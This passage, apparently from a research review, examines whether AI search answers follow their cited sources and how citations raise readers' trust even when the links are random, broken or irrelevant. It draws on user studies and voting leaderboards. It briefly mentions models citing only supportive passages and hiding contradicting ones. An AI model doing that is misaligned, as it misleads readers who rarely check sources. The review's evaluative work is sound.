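The better argument for faithfulness is that checking an answer against its source does not show whether later answers will follow the source if it changes. Suppose the Eskerby library shortens its opening hours and updates its web page (D). A system that learned the old hours in training may continue to give them and cite the page. A check before the change would have found that the page fully supported the answer. An operator who keeps documents up to date therefore has a strong reason to care about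 faithfulness, even if every citation checked so far was correct.

A model that starts from its own answer may also cite a passage that supports that answer and ignore another that contradicts it. A reader who opens only the cited passage would not see the conflicting one. Wallat and colleagues are most concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and even a diligent reader may struggle to judge whether they support the answer.

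Developers need to know what caused an error so they can fix it. If a model misreads a passage, a support check may find nothing that backs the resulting statement. *ContextCite* (2024) points out that a method that traces causes can identify the passage the model misread.

Readers cannot yet get a reliable warning that a claim came from the model's memory. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect such claims by comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. Even among the claims that looked most suspicious, at most 45% had come from memory, so most warnings would have been wrong. The signal mostly reflected whether the model knew the answer, rather than whether it had used the passage.

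## What citations do to readers' trust

Without a reliable warning about which claims to doubt, readers have to open the cited sources to find out. Benchmarks and audits measure trustworthiness, which is how often a system's statements are right and its citations support them. Trust is how much readers believe the answers, or how readily they act on them, and it can increase even if the system hasn't become more trustworthy.

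An unsupported citation does more harm when fewer readers open it. Suppose 1,000 people each read an answer that contains one. If half open the source and 80% of those recognise the problem, 400 readers catch the error. If only 1% open it, eight catch it. Citation precision is the same in both cases. The citation may also make the claim more convincing, which two experiments set out to test.

### Citations from someone else's question

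In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, each at most three sentences long. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations. Participants who saw citations got either valid ones, which were the top Google results for the text of the answer, or random ones, taken from earlier participants' questions.

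Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that controlled for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points over having none. The abstract states that even random citations increased trust, but the paper does not test this difference. Each of the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, so a gap of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The regression also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

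Each citation appeared as a number, and participants could see the web address by moving the pointer over it. Ding and colleagues counted this as checking the citation, so a check did not require reading the page. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). When participants checked random citations, they gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations (p = 0.38).

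Participants chose which answers to check, so this result does not necessarily show that checking removes undeserved trust. Ding and colleagues follow the philosopher Annette Baier in treating trust as the absence of monitoring: a customer who trusts a mechanic does not supervise the repair. On that view, people check the answers they already doubt, and would rate those answers lower whatever they learned from the address. Participants did give lower ratings to the answers they checked, even after the researchers allowed for whether the citations were random. Finding a random citation also did not significantly lower their trust in later answers.

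### One bad link per answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 US adults. Each participant read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI summaries, but the researchers randomly assigned people to one of six presentations: a plain AI answer, a traditional search result, or an AI answer with one addition (reference links, highlighted uncertainty, feedback from other users, or an explanation of the technology). The trust score averages five ratings, each from 1 to 7, of how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer seemed.

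Compared with the plain AI answer, reference links raised trust by 0.09 points, while highlighted uncertainty lowered it by 0.16. The effect of links is small, and its p-value is 0.03 in a test that reshuffles the group assignments, so it is less certain than the main analysis suggests. The effect of links was significant for only three of the nine questions. One of these was about government policy to fight inflation. Google's answer cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation" and included higher spending and tax cuts, which are measures against deflation. Adding the references made people trust this answer more.

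For seven of the questions, the researchers also prepared a version of the answer in which a bad link replaced one of the originals. The bad link was broken for five questions and irrelevant for two. Each participant in the reference group saw this version for three of the seven questions. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link, which was not a significant difference. Participants did not spend significantly more time or click significantly more on those pages, and seeing a bad link in the first answer did not significantly lower their trust overall. Li and Aral conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid.

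The experiment found no evidence that people noticed the bad links, but it doesn't prove that nobody did. The other links in each answer still worked, so a participant could have opened one and found nothing wrong. The click count covers the whole page, including the rating questions, and doesn't show who opened the altered link. The results are also much less precise for irrelevant links, which resemble unsupported citations more than broken links do. Their estimated effect was −0.01 points, with a margin of error of at least 0.13 either way. That margin is larger than the benefit of adding references, so irrelevant links could have cancelled the benefit without the study detecting it.

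### When sources help readers reject a wrong answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, collected ratings and also recorded whether people followed the answers. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. A response could include an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search for themselves. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so a careful reader could often have caught a wrong response.

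The last column of the table treats the reader as a judge and gives Youden's J, here the first percentage minus the second.

| Response | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Explanations led people to follow the assistant more often, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but only slightly. Even with links, people followed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The questions were unusually hard, because the researchers had kept only those that fewer than half of people answered correctly without help. The wrong answer was therefore often the more plausible one, which probably explains the negative values of J.

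When the assistant gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised participants' rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, but fewer of them followed the answer. A survey alone would have suggested that links made people easier to mislead. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) classifies earlier experiments by whether they examined scepticism, verification or reliance, and the results above show why a finding about one may not apply to another.

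### How often people open a source

Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one link in 22% to 28% of the responses that contained links. The participants had a question to answer and no other way to look it up, so people probably check links less often in ordinary use.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor it. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary, and people clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary, and they ended their browsing session more often (26% against 16%). The study is observational, so it cannot establish that the summaries caused the difference,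 though the difference remained after the researchers controlled for query length and form.

The 1% figure may be too low. The researchers collected the search pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after people had seen them, and counted a click only if the next page visited matched one of the first three links. Sielinski's audit found that cited websites can change from one day to the next, so the matching probably missed some clicks. But even if the true figure were five times as high, people would have opened a source from only 5% of the summaries. Google objected to the Pew findings in July 2025, calling the method flawed and the queries unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*.

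People asked to judge an answer may not check it. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students used ChatGPT's references most, but clicked them only about 12% of the time. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with less accurate references.

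| Study | Situation | What counts as a check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Opening a cited page | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Rating trust in answers to one's own questions | Seeing the web address | 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging accuracy | Clicking a reference | About 12% for ChatGPT, the highest |
| Kim and colleagues | Finding the right answer without other searches | Opening at least one source | 22–28% of responses |

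The studies count different things, so their figures are not strictly comparable. None of them shows that readers usually check citations. But many questions aren't important enough to justify the effort of checking, so an unopened link doesn't always mean that the reader's trust is misplaced.

### Votes that reward extra citations

Some leaderboards rank systems by users' votes, so readers' habits directly affect the scores. *Search Arena* (2025) describes a platform where people compare responses from two anonymous search-connected models and vote for the better one. Across more than 12,000 votes, responses with more citations tended to win. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model labelled each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.27) as supporting ones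 (0.29).

These are correlations, and errors by the judge model may have brought the two figures closer. If the judge labelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, the "irrelevant" group would look more popular than it was. Still, a developer who trained a model on such votes could reward citations that don't help the reader.

Votes from experts show a different pattern. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, supporting citations were associated with winning and irrelevant ones with losing. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons. A response with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. A response whose range of cited sources was one standard deviation wider was 1.8 points more likely to win. The voters had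 access to the cited sources, but they also differed from Search Arena's users in expertise and in the questions they asked, so access may not explain the different pattern.

Hou and colleagues tested four judge models without giving them access to the sources, and the models did not reproduce the experts' preferences. All four favoured a wider range of sources more strongly than people did, by 5 to 8 points, and they disagreed about the number of citations.

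### Measuring how hard an answer is to check

If readers rarely check citations because it takes too long, a benchmark could measure how long checking takes. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed 31 annotators as they decided whether the citations in a sentence fully supported it. The sentences came from seven systems' answers to 480 questions. To adjust for reading speed, they divided each time by that annotator's average for answers made up mostly of direct quotes.

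Paraphrasing the quotes made sentences take over 40% longer to check. Answers that GPT-4 wrote without documents, with citations added afterwards, took about three times as long to check as quoted ones, and only 43.4% of their sentences had full support. But annotators rated these answers far more useful than a list of search snippets, so a benchmark that scored only checking time would favour systems that copy text and leave the reader to put it together.

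Speed is also no benefit if readers reach the wrong verdict. *HANSEL* (2026), which tests a tool for checking the work of AI agents that browse the web, reports completion times for the 88 trials in which participants submitted a correct answer. This leaves out anyone who was quickly fooled, so the time needs a success rate beside it. Three other studies measured accuracy, effort or both when they made evidence easier to find:

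- *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that points to the evidence on a web page. Readers' accuracy rose from 71% to 86% on correct answers and from 60% to 70% on wrong ones. They confirmed correct answers 11 seconds faster, but took about as long as before on wrong ones.
- *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compared a ranked list of evidence sentences with an unranked selection. Readers verified 94% of claims successfully with the ranking, compared with 74% without it, and read 2.48 sentences on average instead of 3.85.
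- *HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts in a question that an answer relied on. This cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds, but the paper also cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

PageGuide reports separate figures for right and wrong answers. This is especially useful because a design that merely makes people more willing to agree would improve only the figure for right answers.

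A benchmark could also weight each bad citation by the chance that it goes unnoticed. If a share o of readers open the source and a share d of those notice the problem, the weight is 1 − o × d. The table shows this weight for the three citations in the original Eskerby answer, using invented values for d.

| Bad citation | d | Unnoticed if 1% open it | If 25% open it | If everyone opens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
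| The review that does not exist (F) | 95% | 99% | 76% | 5% |
| Opening hours cited for the repair bill (D) | 90% | 99% | 78% | 10% |
| News report with a different reopening date (B) | 40% | Over 99% | 90% | 60% |

The appropriate weights depend on who will use the system. If readers hardly ever open a source, the weights are almost equal, and a simple count of bad citations works just as well. A lawyer who opens every source is 12 times as likely to miss the wrong date as the invented review.

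None of these experiments measured d for different kinds of bad citation, so any weights would be guesses for now. An experiment to measure it would need to plant each kind in otherwise similar answers and randomly assign some readers to open the sources. Random assignment would also avoid the self-selection in Ding and colleagues' experiment. Li and Aral planted broken and irrelevant links but did not ask anyone to look for them.
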